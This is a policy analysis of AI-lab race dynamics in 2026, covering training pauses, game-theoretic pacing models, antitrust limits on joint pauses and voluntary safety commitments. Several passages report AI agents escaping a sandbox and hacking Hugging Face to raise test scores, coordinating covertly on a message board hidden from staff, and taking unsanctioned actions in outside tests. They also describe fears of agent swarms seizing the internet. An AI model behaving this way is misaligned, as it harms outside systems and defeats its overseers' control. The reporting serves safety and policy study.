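### How real companies differ from the teams in the model

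Each team in the model chooses its safety level once, whereas a real company can pause, watch its rivals and start again. But a pause may use up some of the company's lead, and a long one could make it harder to pause again. If a company 0.4 ahead lost half of that lead during a pause and the race then continued under the same formula, its safety level would fall from 0.8 to 0.4.

The model also has only one winner. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) point out in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* that AI development may instead be a perpetual race, in which companies try to stay ahead of one another with no finish line. Coming second then hurts a company far less, as has been true so far for companies selling AI models. But when the gap between companies is small, each still has a reason to hurry.

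The race model's most doubtful assumption is that safety work always slows a company down. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), writes in *An Alien Mind* that concrete progress on alignment, the work of getting AI systems to behave as people intend, has mostly come with general progress in AI. One example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains an AI system on people's judgements of its answers and was key to the first AI assistants. The race model fits decisions about release dates better than it fits research, because this kind of safety work improves the product, while delaying a finished system for more tests does not.

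Nobody can measure a company's lead or enmity on these scales, so the percentages are not forecasts. The more robust conclusion is that a company with a close rival has less room for caution than one with a distant rival.

### Why customers and courts may not correct this

Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, reach a similar conclusion with an economic argument. Responsible development requires spending on testing and research, and sometimes means abandoning a profitable product. It also takes time, which hurts a company if being first to market brings an advantage. An early leader may be able to keep its methods secret, make it inconvenient for users to switch, and secure scarce chips, data and researchers before anyone else.

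Askell and colleagues argue that customers, courts and regulators put less pressure for safety on AI companies than on companies in other industries, partly because buyers cannot judge how safe a complex model is. Companies that would all prefer lower risk then face a collective action problem, much like a prisoner's dilemma.

This argument holds even if executives are not greedy. The paper mostly assumes that companies care only about profit, but its authors use this as a worst case and find it implausible. They also warn that the assumption can be self-fulfilling, presumably because a company that expects ruthless rivals has less reason to hold back.

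"The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development" lists five conditions that make cooperation more likely: high trust, large gains if everyone cooperates, limited losses for a company that cooperates when others don't, limited gains for a company that exploits others' cooperation, and large losses if nobody cooperates. The last four correspond to the four payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt. For a company thinking of slowing down alone, the most important condition is that its losses are limited if nobody follows.

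Those losses may be smaller than the argument suggests. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that late entrants often do better than pioneers, because they can learn from the pioneer's research and mistakes. If being first is worth little in AI, companies have less reason to cut corners. Anthropic was behind OpenAI in revenue in 2025 but passed it in the second quarter of 2026, according to Tech Brew's *The frontier race upset* (2026). A company that falls behind can evidently catch up, but a leader can also lose its position within a year, which gives companies a reason to be nervous about any delay.

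### Customers, investors and staff

OpenAI announced in August that it was slowing down. Within hours of the announcement, quarterly financial figures for OpenAI and Anthropic became public. Anthropic's revenue had more than doubled from the previous quarter to $11.6 billion. OpenAI's had grown 18 percent to about $6.7 billion, and its loss had widened from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, describes both companies as competing to look attentive to safety without slowing so much that customers switch to a more capable model.

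Investors add to the pressure. A company with losses like OpenAI's depends on investors to keep funding it, and both OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly preparing to go public at valuations of around a trillion dollars. In *Will Anthropic slow down?*, Heath (2026) expects that the market would have reacted strongly if OpenAI had already been listed when it slowed down. Some Anthropic investors wanted its chief executive, Dario Amodei, to tone down his warnings about AI, according to a report cited in Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), but another investor told Axios that the warnings were credible.

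Employees often push towards restraint. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) quotes Andrew Freedman, head of the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, who argued that OpenAI would lose even more researchers without a pause. Several senior safety staff had already left. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reported that the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September over what he saw as a reckless race between Anthropic and OpenAI. But researchers who want to work on the strongest models may leave a company that falls behind. Either kind of departure harms a developer whose main scarce resource is people.

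Good intentions can also add to the pressure, because a company that believes it is more careful than its rivals can see staying ahead as a safety measure. Anthropic used this reasoning in early 2026 when it withdrew a promise to stop training models that crossed certain danger thresholds. It argued that the world could end up less safe if one developer paused while less careful ones continued, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Pachocki recalls a related belief among OpenAI staff that building at very large scale was the only way to stay at the frontier and influence what powerful AI would do.

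The argument is sound if the company is more careful and its pause would not change what others do. But every developer can make it, and they cannot all be the most careful. In the race model, distrust of a rival works much like a higher *e*, because the rival's win looks closer to a disaster. Raising *e* from 0.5 to 1 cuts the safety level of a team with a lead of 0.4 from 0.8 to 0.4. In the summer of 2026, neither company had a clear claim to be the careful one, since agents from both gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests. Axios reported that the UK's AI Security Institute also recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in its own tests, two by an OpenAI model and the rest by Anthropic's.

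### OpenAI's training pause and the Astra delay

In July 2026, OpenAI agents working on a cybersecurity test escaped from their sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep them off the internet. They broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and four other services, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*. They were trying to score higher on the test. OpenAI staff later said that the agents had collaborated for months beforehand by leaving notes on a message board that employees did not know existed. Redwood Research, one of the outside groups OpenAI asked to investigate, attributed the behaviour to score-seeking and not to a longer-term scheme, Nolan reports.

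OpenAI first stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error with rewards) for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company used the time to secure its research systems and extend its monitoring. Smaller-scale training and customer products continued.

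The second slowdown concerned Astra, a model that was not involved in the breach. On 7 August, OpenAI concluded that Astra might have reached the "Critical" level of cybersecurity ability under its own safety policy. A model at this level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without human help. The Straits Times' *OpenAI pauses AI model work amid cyber concerns* (2026) reported the next day that OpenAI had paused some work on Astra and postponed its wider release.

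| What OpenAI held back | How long |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on its latest models for release | Two weeks after the Hugging Face breach |
| Its largest reinforcement learning run | Longer than two weeks, until 28 August |
| Parts of Astra's development and its release | Several weeks, until a limited release on 3 September |
| Some smaller experimental runs | Still on hold on 1 September |

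These dates come mainly from OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). Less than four weeks passed between the 7 August finding and Astra's first release. The two slowdowns overlapped because the two-week pause covered some of Astra's training.

### What the delay cost

OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no total. Experts told Forlini that the computing power for investigating the breach probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. In the second quarter, OpenAI took in $15 million about every five hours. The new monitoring is a larger burden because it is ongoing. It adds roughly 20 percent to the computing cost of running the models it covers. If half of a company's use of its models needed such monitoring, the total cost of running them would rise by about a tenth, an expense that a less cautious rival would not have.

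The pause did not obviously set OpenAI's research back. Fortune (2026) reported that the company's researchers ran more experiments per person in mid-August than at any time since it began counting in January 2025. According to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026), OpenAI said when Astra came out that it surpassed Anthropic's most advanced models. Five days later, OpenAI revealed that a still stronger, unreleased model had proved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. The commercial setback was more visible. Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) observed that OpenAI had fallen behind its rivals' pace of releasing models, though the pause probably explains only part of that.

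Astra also behaved better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In tests where models could attack surrounding systems instead of solving a very hard task, Sol tried to attack 56 percent of the time and Astra never did. OpenAI credits several long-running research projects for the improvement, so a few weeks of delay cannot explain most of it.

### Whether rivals used the time

OpenAI's rivals kept releasing products. In the week OpenAI announced its slowdown, Anthropic added its Mythos 5 model to a service that scans businesses' code for flaws, and Google gave its Gemini assistant new abilities in workplace chat, according to Info-Tech Research Group's *Big 5 AI Vendor Roundup* (2026). Anthropic also released a new model, Fable 5.1, shortly before Astra came out. *Anthropic has some alignment problems*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, suggests that Anthropic had finished training Fable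 5.1 some time before releasing it. None of these releases shows that a competitor sped up because OpenAI slowed down.

Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival, was slowing down too. On 14 August, it said that its safeguards made a pause on its most capable models unnecessary. On 31 August, its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) disclosed that it had paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning on unreleased models for several weeks after its own security incidents. Most of that training had resumed by then. The two companies were probably holding back similar work at the same time for part of the summer, although the public knew about only one of the pauses. OpenAI's pause is therefore a poor test of what happens when a company slows down and its main rival does not.

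In April, Anthropic froze all changes to its reinforcement learning environments for about a month because it was producing them faster than it could check them. It flagged more than 10 percent of them for problems. Around the same time, it moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams stopped developing most new features. Its revenue still more than doubled that quarter. The month's disruption did not drive customers away, but they were mostly buying existing products, so the revenue growth is not evidence of what a longer freeze would have cost.

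These episodes suggest that a leading developer can slow part of its work for a few weeks without serious harm to its business. They are weak evidence about longer slowdowns. Companies disclose the pauses they make, but a company that considers a pause and rejects it as too damaging has nothing to announce, so the known cases probably make restraint look easier than it is. Both companies had also just had embarrassing security failures, which gave them self-interested reasons to stop. A developer with no such incident would find it harder to explain a delay to its investors.

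A month's pause may also come to set a company back further than it would now, because a rival could make more progress in that time if AI systems take over more of the research. Pachocki promises that OpenAI will hold back further scaling on its own if necessary, but he also wants safety standards that apply to every developer. Freedman told Axios that the length of such pauses would depend on market pressure and on how hard it is for a company to verify that its own models are aligned. Verification could take a careful company months, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has yet held back its main training for that long while a close rival carried on.

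## Whether companies can slow down together without a law

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each held back some of their training without having agreed to. A longer slowdown would be easier if each could count on the other to slow down too. Both could then practise pacing, which means limiting the growth of AI capability to a rate that safety work can match, without necessarily stopping. Game theory can suggest when rivals would keep to such a pace out of self-interest, and competition law determines whether they may agree on one.

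### Two companies and a moving safety threshold

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, model two companies that care only about profit. Each picks a speed, from 0 for a pause to 1 for a full race, and can change it at any time, whereas the teams in *Racing to the Precipice* choose their precautions only once. A company's capability is the sum of its past speeds. A safety threshold rises at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. This threshold represents the capability that people can handle safely, given the state of alignment research or the readiness of institutions.

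There is no danger while neither company is above the threshold. Once the more capable company passes it, a disaster can happen at any moment, and the risk stays the same or grows as the company moves further past it. A disaster permanently ends both companies' profits. The risk comes from existing capability, so it continues during a pause until the threshold rises to that level.

Before any disaster, a company racing at full speed increases its own profit at a rate α and reduces its rival's at a rate β. Fudenberg and Koh assume that α is larger than β, so both companies earn more when they advance equally. The companies also discount future profits at a rate *r*, since money is worth more to them now than later.

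Suppose the companies are level and exactly at the threshold. If both pace, they develop at speed *g* and never face any risk. If both race, each company's profit grows faster by (1 − *g*)(α − β), because the rival's extra speed cancels part of the gain from its own. Racing together is therefore worthwhile only if the disaster rate, λ, is lower than that. A company that is ahead and slows down alone gives up more, (1 − *g*)α, because its rival doesn't slow down in return. These two amounts separate three cases:

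- If λ is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), only racing can last.
- If λ is between the two amounts, either racing or pacing can last.
- If λ is above (1 − *g*)α, pacing can last but permanent racing cannot.

When the risk rises with distance from the threshold, λ is the constant disaster rate that would make racing equally valuable.

To compare the cases with invented numbers, let α be 0.6 a year, β 0.4, *g* 0.5 and *r* 0.3. The boundaries are then disaster rates of 0.1 and 0.3 a year. Pacing forever is worth 1 / (*r* − *g*(α − β)), or five years of current profit. Racing forever is worth 1 / (*r* − (α − β) + λ).

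| Disaster rate per year | Value if both race | Value if both pace | What can last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 6.7 | 5 | Only racing |
| 0.2 | 3.3 | 5 | Racing or pacing |
| 0.4 | 2 | 5 | Only pacing |

At a rate of 0.05, the chance of disaster is about 5 percent every year, and the companies still race. Neither company wishes that both had held back, so this isn't a prisoner's dilemma, and no pact or inspection would change their minds. People outside the companies might well object, but a disaster costs these companies only their own future profits, so they can accept a risk that is much too high for everyone else.

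At 0.2, the companies are in something close to a stag hunt. Both prefer pacing, but neither can bring it about by slowing down alone. Fudenberg and Koh give an example in which a company with a small lead slows down while its rival keeps racing. The company ends up with a value of 0.3396, compared with 0.3448 if it had raced from the start. The loss is only about 1.5 percent, but a profit-maximising company that expects its rival to race will still race.

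At 0.4, the leading company would slow down even if its rival never did. Only the leader's capability determines the risk, so the leader, unlike its rival, can remove the danger by itself until the rival catches up.

### How pacing begins

If one company is ahead, it loses its lead by pacing. The company behind races until it catches up, while the leader holds its position or pauses, sometimes after a final period of racing. Once they are level and the threshold has caught up, both move at speed *g*. In one version of the arrangement, if either company departs from this pace, both race forever, and the prospect of that race deters them from departing.

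The companies must start the pause before they are too far above the threshold. During a pause, their profits stop growing while the risk continues, so a long wait may be worse for them than racing. With the invented numbers and a disaster rate of 0.2, two companies level with each other would wait for safety work to catch up only if that took less than about 1.6 years.

Companies may also cooperate in a way that exposes everyone to disaster. Fudenberg and Koh show that in part of the middle range, two companies can both earn more by taking turns developing above the threshold than by pacing.

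Faster safety progress makes pacing more likely. It lowers the risk of racing, which weakens the incentive to pace, but it also lets a company that paces grow almost as quickly as one that races. Under the model's assumptions, the second effect is stronger. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.75 in the example, the boundaries fall from 0.1 and 0.3 to 0.05 and 0.15, so permanent racing is no longer stable at a disaster rate of 0.2. But faster safety work does not guarantee pacing. If the risk starts at zero and grows in proportion to distance from the threshold, racing can remain stable even when safety work advances almost as fast as capability.

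### Models that rivals cannot see

The analysis so far assumes that each company immediately sees what the other has built, but real companies have internal models that outsiders know little about. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a delay between developing a model and deploying it, and a rival learns of the model only when it is deployed. A company that speeds up can build a lead in secret. If the delay is six months and *g* is 0.5, the lead equals three months of full-speed development. The rival may respond by racing, but it cannot undo that lead.

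Pacing is impossible in the low range and can last in the high range, whatever the delay. In the middle range, it can last only if the delay is short enough. With the invented numbers, the delay can be up to about 2.9 years at a disaster rate of 0.2, but only about six months at a rate of 0.12. Companies that consider the danger barely serious enough to justify slowing down can therefore tolerate very little secrecy.

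Fudenberg and Koh conclude that companies can benefit from committing to reveal internal progress, for example by admitting an outside evaluator such as METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and investigates incidents. In their analysis, companies can respond when a rival breaks its word, so quick detection makes cheating less profitable. *Racing to the Precipice* found that ignorance of capabilities made a race safer, but its teams could not respond to a rival in this way.

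### Where the model may mislead

In the model, both companies know where the threshold is and how dangerous it is to pass it, but real companies disagree about both. If one company believes the disaster rate is 0.2 and the other believes it is 0.05, the second will race, and evidence that the first is holding back won't change that. There are also more than two real companies, and all of them would have to share the same view of the danger.

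The safety threshold rises at the same speed however much companies spend on safety and whether or not they pause capability work. But if OpenAI's chief scientist is right that alignment has mostly advanced together with general progress in AI, a slowdown would also slow the threshold's rise and so benefit companies less.

The model also keeps the companies' top speed constant, so it leaves out AI that speeds up AI research. METR found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026). If a lead makes research faster, a secret lead could keep growing after the rival discovers it, which would make pacing harder to sustain than the model suggests.

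The version with hidden models assumes that a model earns nothing and endangers nobody until the company deploys it. This is clearly unrealistic, because the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were running inside OpenAI. Some other simplifications make pacing look harder than it is. For example, Fudenberg and Koh point out that companies would pace more readily if they cared about the harm a disaster does to other people.

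Even in the middle range, the model cannot predict whether companies will race or pace, because both outcomes are stable. The outcome depends largely on what each company expects the others to do. An agreement is the obvious way to settle those expectations.

### Antitrust law and a joint pause

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against anticompetitive agreements, prohibits contracts and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) explains why a joint pause could violate it. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing their benefits for competition against their harms, an approach known as the rule of reason. But they condemn a few kinds as illegal *per se*, without considering any justification. A deal between competitors to limit output is a standard example, and a joint pause is, in form, a deal to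 stop developing and releasing products.

The legal risk depends on how firmly the companies commit themselves. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett propose a scheme in which evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses work on it. The other developers hear about the result and pause work on similar models until someone has investigated the danger and the models meet agreed safety thresholds.

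Suppose company A's model fails a test because it can help design a biological weapon. In the voluntary version, A pauses and B decides for itself what to do. Section 1 requires an agreement, so this raises little concern. In a second version, A and B each sign a contract with the same auditor, which runs the tests and triggers the pauses. This is easier to defend than an open pact because A and B have promised each other nothing directly, but A's failed test still keeps B's product off the market. In the most formal version, A and B promise each other to pause. A court could treat that as a plain restriction of output and condemn it *per se*.

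The features that make a pause credible therefore also increase the legal risk. To trust one another, companies need commitments, notice of failed tests, verification and consequences for cheating. In court, these would be evidence of an agreement and its terms.

A company could reply that the pause protects the public, but the Supreme Court has rejected a similar defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an engineers' association argued that competitive bidding would lead to dangerous work. The Court saw this as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act, which assumes that competition produces better results. Felstead allows that judges might be more lenient about AI because the risks are catastrophic and fall largely on people outside any transaction. No company can be sure of that in advance, and private plaintiffs can claim three times their losses.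 State attorneys general may also sue, even if the federal government chooses not to.

The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission have opened an inquiry into their guidance on cooperation between competitors. In new guidance, the agencies could describe when they would judge a safety pause under the more lenient rule of reason. That would reassure companies about federal enforcement, but less about private lawsuits and state prosecutors.

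Congress could go further by passing a statute that required frontier developers to stop when their models crossed certain capability thresholds. A and B would then both pause to comply with the law. Obeying a legal duty is not a conspiracy, so most of the antitrust problem would disappear without any exemption for private deals. Some of it could remain if companies also agreed to pause for longer than the law required.

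### The appeals of 2026

In June, Anthropic's research institute published "When AI Builds Itself", an essay on fully automated AI research, also known as recursive self-improvement. Anthropic wrote that it expected to slow or pause its work if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. Felstead quotes its view that a pause by one company "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider deliberation that is missing. In 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, had called on all laboratories to pause large training runs for six months, whether or not others verifiably did the same. Tens of thousands of people signed its letter, but no laboratory paused.

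In the middle range of the model, pacing is sustained because a company holds back as long as its rival does. Anthropic's offer resembles this behaviour. It also implies that Anthropic did not think the danger was great enough to justify a full pause alone.

In July, employees of frontier AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement that had 1,386 signatures by mid-September. They urged the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools that pacing would need. This was a more modest request than asking for an immediate slowdown, and it fits the finding that companies must be able to see one another's progress.

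Anthropic's chief executive went further in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI progress had accelerated sharply since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its next generation. The second was the Hugging Face attack. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months, a more capable swarm of agents, as badly misaligned as OpenAI's, could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers. He thought that even one or two extra years before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time to improve alignment.

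Amodei's plan had three steps. Companies would first admit embedded evaluators, outside experts with access similar to an employee's, and Anthropic committed to this immediately. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. The last step was coordination with authoritarian governments, including China's. Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination between companies were "legally challenging" and would need government support, which is consistent with Felstead's analysis.

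OpenAI's Sam Altman, SpaceX's Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis soon expressed support. Their endorsements did not commit them to any particular speed, and an executive who intended to keep racing could have endorsed the idea too. But such statements can still be useful in a stag hunt, because someone who prefers mutual restraint has good reason to tell the others.

### David Sacks's reply

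David Sacks, who chairs President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, told Anthropic and OpenAI to go ahead and slow down, saying the simplest way to avoid building superintelligence was for them "to agree not to build it" (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). He rejected any suspension of antitrust law because he thought this would let the companies form a cartel. He also opposed an approval process that would replace product liability and questioned METR's independence.

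Sacks is right that a company needs no permission to slow down. OpenAI and Anthropic had both just done so. In the model, his advice would be enough if the disaster rate were high, because the leading company would hold back in its own interest. In the middle range, companies could also slow down without a law, but only if each expected the others to do the same and could see the others' internal models soon enough. In the low range, companies would not want to slow down.

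Sacks thinks the fears are overblown. CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* quotes him: "I think this is becoming a panic". If he is right and the companies agree with him, they will probably keep racing. That would be harmless if the danger to the public were also negligible, but companies can profit from taking risks that the public would not accept.

His advice is also legally risky because he tells companies to "agree" not to build superintelligence while refusing to change antitrust law. A formal agreement is the kind of pause most likely to break that law. A sympathetic federal government might decline to sue, but it could not stop every state or private plaintiff from doing so.

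Product liability could make careless development more expensive, and the European Union is extending it to standalone software. From 9 December 2026, a software maker can be liable there without being at fault. In the model, however, a disaster already costs a company all its future profits, so liability would do more to prevent smaller harms than to stop a race.

Nobody knows which range the companies are in, but Anthropic's choices are some evidence. The Straits Times reports that in November Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, although Amodei recommended 60 to 90 days. This suggests that Anthropic was willing to accept a short delay alone but wanted its rivals bound before it accepted a longer one. It may also have wanted to try a short wait first.

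### What a law would add

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes five principles for legislation. Amodei heads a company that the law would regulate, so the principles are one account of what is needed, and hardly a neutral one. The details below follow a summary in the newsletter post *AI* (Parekh, 2026).

| Principle | What would change for a frontier developer |
|---|---|
| Risk assessment | It would assess each frontier model when training or internal use begins, and disclose serious incidents |
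| Testing and auditing | Government agencies or licensed third parties would test its models, and government could block a release or an internal training run |
| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders with employee-like access would check its safety practices, as bank supervisors do |
| Speed limit | It would wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one |
| Pacing the frontier | It could not train or deploy models past a capability threshold without matching safety and security |

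Embedded evaluators and assessments of internal models would reduce the secrecy that makes pacing fragile. Companies can accept both voluntarily, but a law would also cover those that refuse. A regulator's power to block training would matter most when the companies do not fear a disaster enough to slow down by themselves. They would then hold back because of the regulator, which could weigh the public's losses as well as the companies' own.

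The speed limit is meant to slow recursive self-improvement. Even if training a model took no time at all, a 14-day wait would allow up to 26 rounds of improvement a year, while a 90-day wait would allow only four. Training now takes much longer than a short wait, so the wait would slow a company only slightly. It would slow the company much more if AI made each round of development very fast.

Capability thresholds would come closest to the model's idea of pacing, because developers could advance only as fast as their safety work allowed. In September, Amodei also considered limiting the computing power companies use for capabilities research. He now prefers thresholds because they reward a company for making its models safer. But safety is harder to measure than computing power. Someone would have to decide what level of safety matches a given capability, and developers would dispute a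 decision that could stop an expensive training run. Amodei wants a defined administrative process so that officials cannot make such decisions arbitrarily or in secret.

The principles would not replace other rules. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Amodei argues a federal law should mainly set a minimum and let states pass stricter rules on most matters. Complying with the law would also not protect companies from liability. This answers part of Sacks's complaint, since an approval process would add to product liability rather than replace it.

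OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, on the same day. In it, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they want AI companies to agree on the limits and to require safeguards before each step up. Parekh notes that the proposal includes no role for government, no waiting period and no enforcement. Without a supporting statute, an agreement between companies on those limits would face the antitrust problem that Felstead describes.

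### Whether a law would protect incumbents

Some critics suspect that the largest companies want regulation because it would keep competitors out. Fudenberg and Koh name the writer Cory Doctorow and the investor Ben Horowitz among those who warn that government intervention could mainly protect established firms and their profits. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public when its chief executive called for everyone to slow down. A rule that froze the industry at that moment could have preserved Anthropic's position.

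A well-designed law would hold back the leaders first. Parekh reports that Amodei's framework applies only to companies at or near the frontier. A start-up far behind would not have to follow it until it caught up. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, pacing also makes the leader wait while its rival closes the gap. An unregulated race might entrench a leader more than such a law would, especially if the most capable AI system is also the best at building the next one.

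Karpf mainly objects to the industry policing itself. That is a good argument against letting Anthropic or a group of companies set the pace, but it supports giving the job to a public agency. The agency would need its own expertise, because it could otherwise come to depend on the companies or on evaluators close to them.

The model assumes that a company's progress adds more to its own profit than a rival's progress takes away. Without that assumption, two companies could gain by slowing down together even if AI posed no danger, which is the ordinary motive for a cartel. OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenues both rose in the second quarter of 2026 as their AI models improved, which fits the assumption. But OpenAI's losses also grew, and a company in that position might welcome an agreed slowdown for financial reasons. Because the model cannot show whether the companies' motives are honest,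 Felstead wants any legal route for coordination to be narrow, with conditions that prevent companies from using it as cover for collusion.

Even a law that covers only frontier models could favour established companies. A challenger would have to pay the full cost of testing and evaluators just as it became a serious competitor, while the leaders would already have staff for this work. The problem could be worse for developers that let anyone download their models, because they cannot keep safeguards in place on other people's computers. If no downloadable model above a certain capability could meet the safety standard, the law would reserve the frontier for companies that keep their best models closed, including Anthropic and OpenAI.

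## What voluntary commitments have delivered

Frontier developers have made three rounds of public promises to governments since 2023, and most also have their own safety policies. Companies have been best at keeping promises that also help them sell products, while promises to stop work on a dangerous model have proved easy to withdraw.

### The 2023 White House commitments

Seven companies signed the first round in July 2023. Eight more joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. All 16 accepted the same eight commitments, which ranged from testing models for dangerous abilities to labelling AI-generated images and sound.

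*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) assessed how far the companies had kept their commitments by the end of 2024. It divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had a programme to detect insider threats. Two researchers separately scored every company on every indicator, using only what the company had published. They agreed on about three-quarters of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

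The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI came first with 83 percent and Apple last with 13 percent, and no company satisfied every indicator. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, averaged 74 percent, compared with 41 percent for the other ten companies. Scores also varied widely between promises.

| Promise | How the companies did |
|---|---|
| Report what their models can do | All 16 did |
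| Label AI-generated images and sound | Average score of 92% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | Average score of 34%; eight companies scored zero |
| Protect model weights from theft | Average score of 17%; eleven companies scored zero |
| Test for every kind of risk listed | Two did |
| Share non-public safety information with the government | Two did |
| Empower trust and safety teams | Two did |
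| Help citizens understand AI | None did |

A zero means only that the researchers found no public evidence. Companies had not promised to publish most of this information, and one that guards its weights well may withhold details that would help a thief. The weights are also among a developer's most valuable property, so the 17 percent figure probably understates actual security.

The score for labelling is too generous because half of the companies had no image or sound models and so kept the promise without doing anything. Meta earned a point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents detection of child sexual abuse material.

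It is also unclear how much the promises changed what companies do. Every company reports what its models can do, but companies have reason to do this anyway because it advertises their products. The July 2023 signatories scored 69 percent on average, and the September group scored 45 percent. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group scored higher because the commitments fitted its business practices better.

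Wang and colleagues put much of the blame on the design of the commitments. The wording was often vague, as when companies agreed to "commit generally" to advancing privacy, and nobody was assigned to monitor what the companies did. Some companies promised to protect model weights although they largely do not develop models. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would count as completion, and suggest that companies publish a progress report after six months.

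### The 2024 Seoul commitments

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies made a more specific promise to the British and South Korean governments. By 10 February 2025, each would publish a safety framework, which is a policy for evaluating and managing severe risks from its most advanced models.

Nine days after the deadline, The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, reported that ten of the 16 companies had not publicly fulfilled every part of the promise. It gave six companies an F, and its highest grade was a B−, for Anthropic. It also found that the companies' risk thresholds, including those of OpenAI and Microsoft, were vague and incomplete.

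METR's March 2025 list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, covers 20 companies because four more had joined by then. Twelve had published a framework, though xAI's was still a draft. Six had published nothing: Mistral AI, Inflection AI, Zhipu AI, Minimax, 01.AI and the Technology Innovation Institute. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework dealt with AI that runs on devices. The number was still twelve in December 2025, ten months after the deadline, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

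METR also compared what the twelve frameworks contain. All describe safeguards for released models and some form of oversight. Nine set conditions for halting a release, and eight for halting development. Only seven explain how the company will bring out a model's full abilities during tests, which could otherwise miss a dangerous ability. These counts cover only what the companies wrote, which they may not follow.

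Some of the conditions for stopping have since disappeared or weakened. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranked Anthropic first overall and in five of six areas, with a grade of C+. Seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Of the three companies that failed, xAI and Mistral had made the Seoul promise, and DeepSeek is not on METR's list.

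The reviewers concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped commitments to pause development near specified danger thresholds. All four were among the eight companies whose frameworks had contained conditions for halting development. Several companies had also taken on military work that they once broadly prohibited.

There are three reasons to treat the grades with caution. The Future of Life Institute campaigns for strong action against catastrophic AI risk, and several of its reviewers share its concerns. Four of the nine companies did not answer its survey, so their grades are based largely on public documents. Mistral objected that the index penalises developers of models that anyone can download, because their customers add safety controls themselves. The finding about pause commitments is easier to check, because the companies' old and new policies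 are public.

### Escape clauses

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, in the version of April 2025, includes an explicit exit. Under this policy, a model with "High" capability in an area such as biology or cybersecurity needs sufficient safeguards before release. A model with "Critical" capability also needs them during development. But if a rival develops or releases such a model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements in that area. It must first rigorously confirm what the rival has done, and three conditions apply:

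- The change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- OpenAI must publicly acknowledge the change.
- OpenAI's safeguards must remain more protective than the rival's, and it must share information to support that claim.

The last condition is easy to meet if the rival is careless. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards block 95 of every 100 attempts at misuse and the rival's block 50. OpenAI could weaken its safeguards until they blocked only 51 and still be more protective. The first condition is stricter, but it is easiest to meet when the rival's safeguards are weakest, because a second unprotected model adds less danger if terrorists can already get help from one.

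This reasoning fits misuse but not loss of control, because each poorly controlled model adds a separate danger. The clause applies to every risk category OpenAI tracks, including self-improving AI, so a lot depends on how honestly OpenAI applies the first condition. A group of senior safety staff makes a recommendation, and the company's leadership decides.

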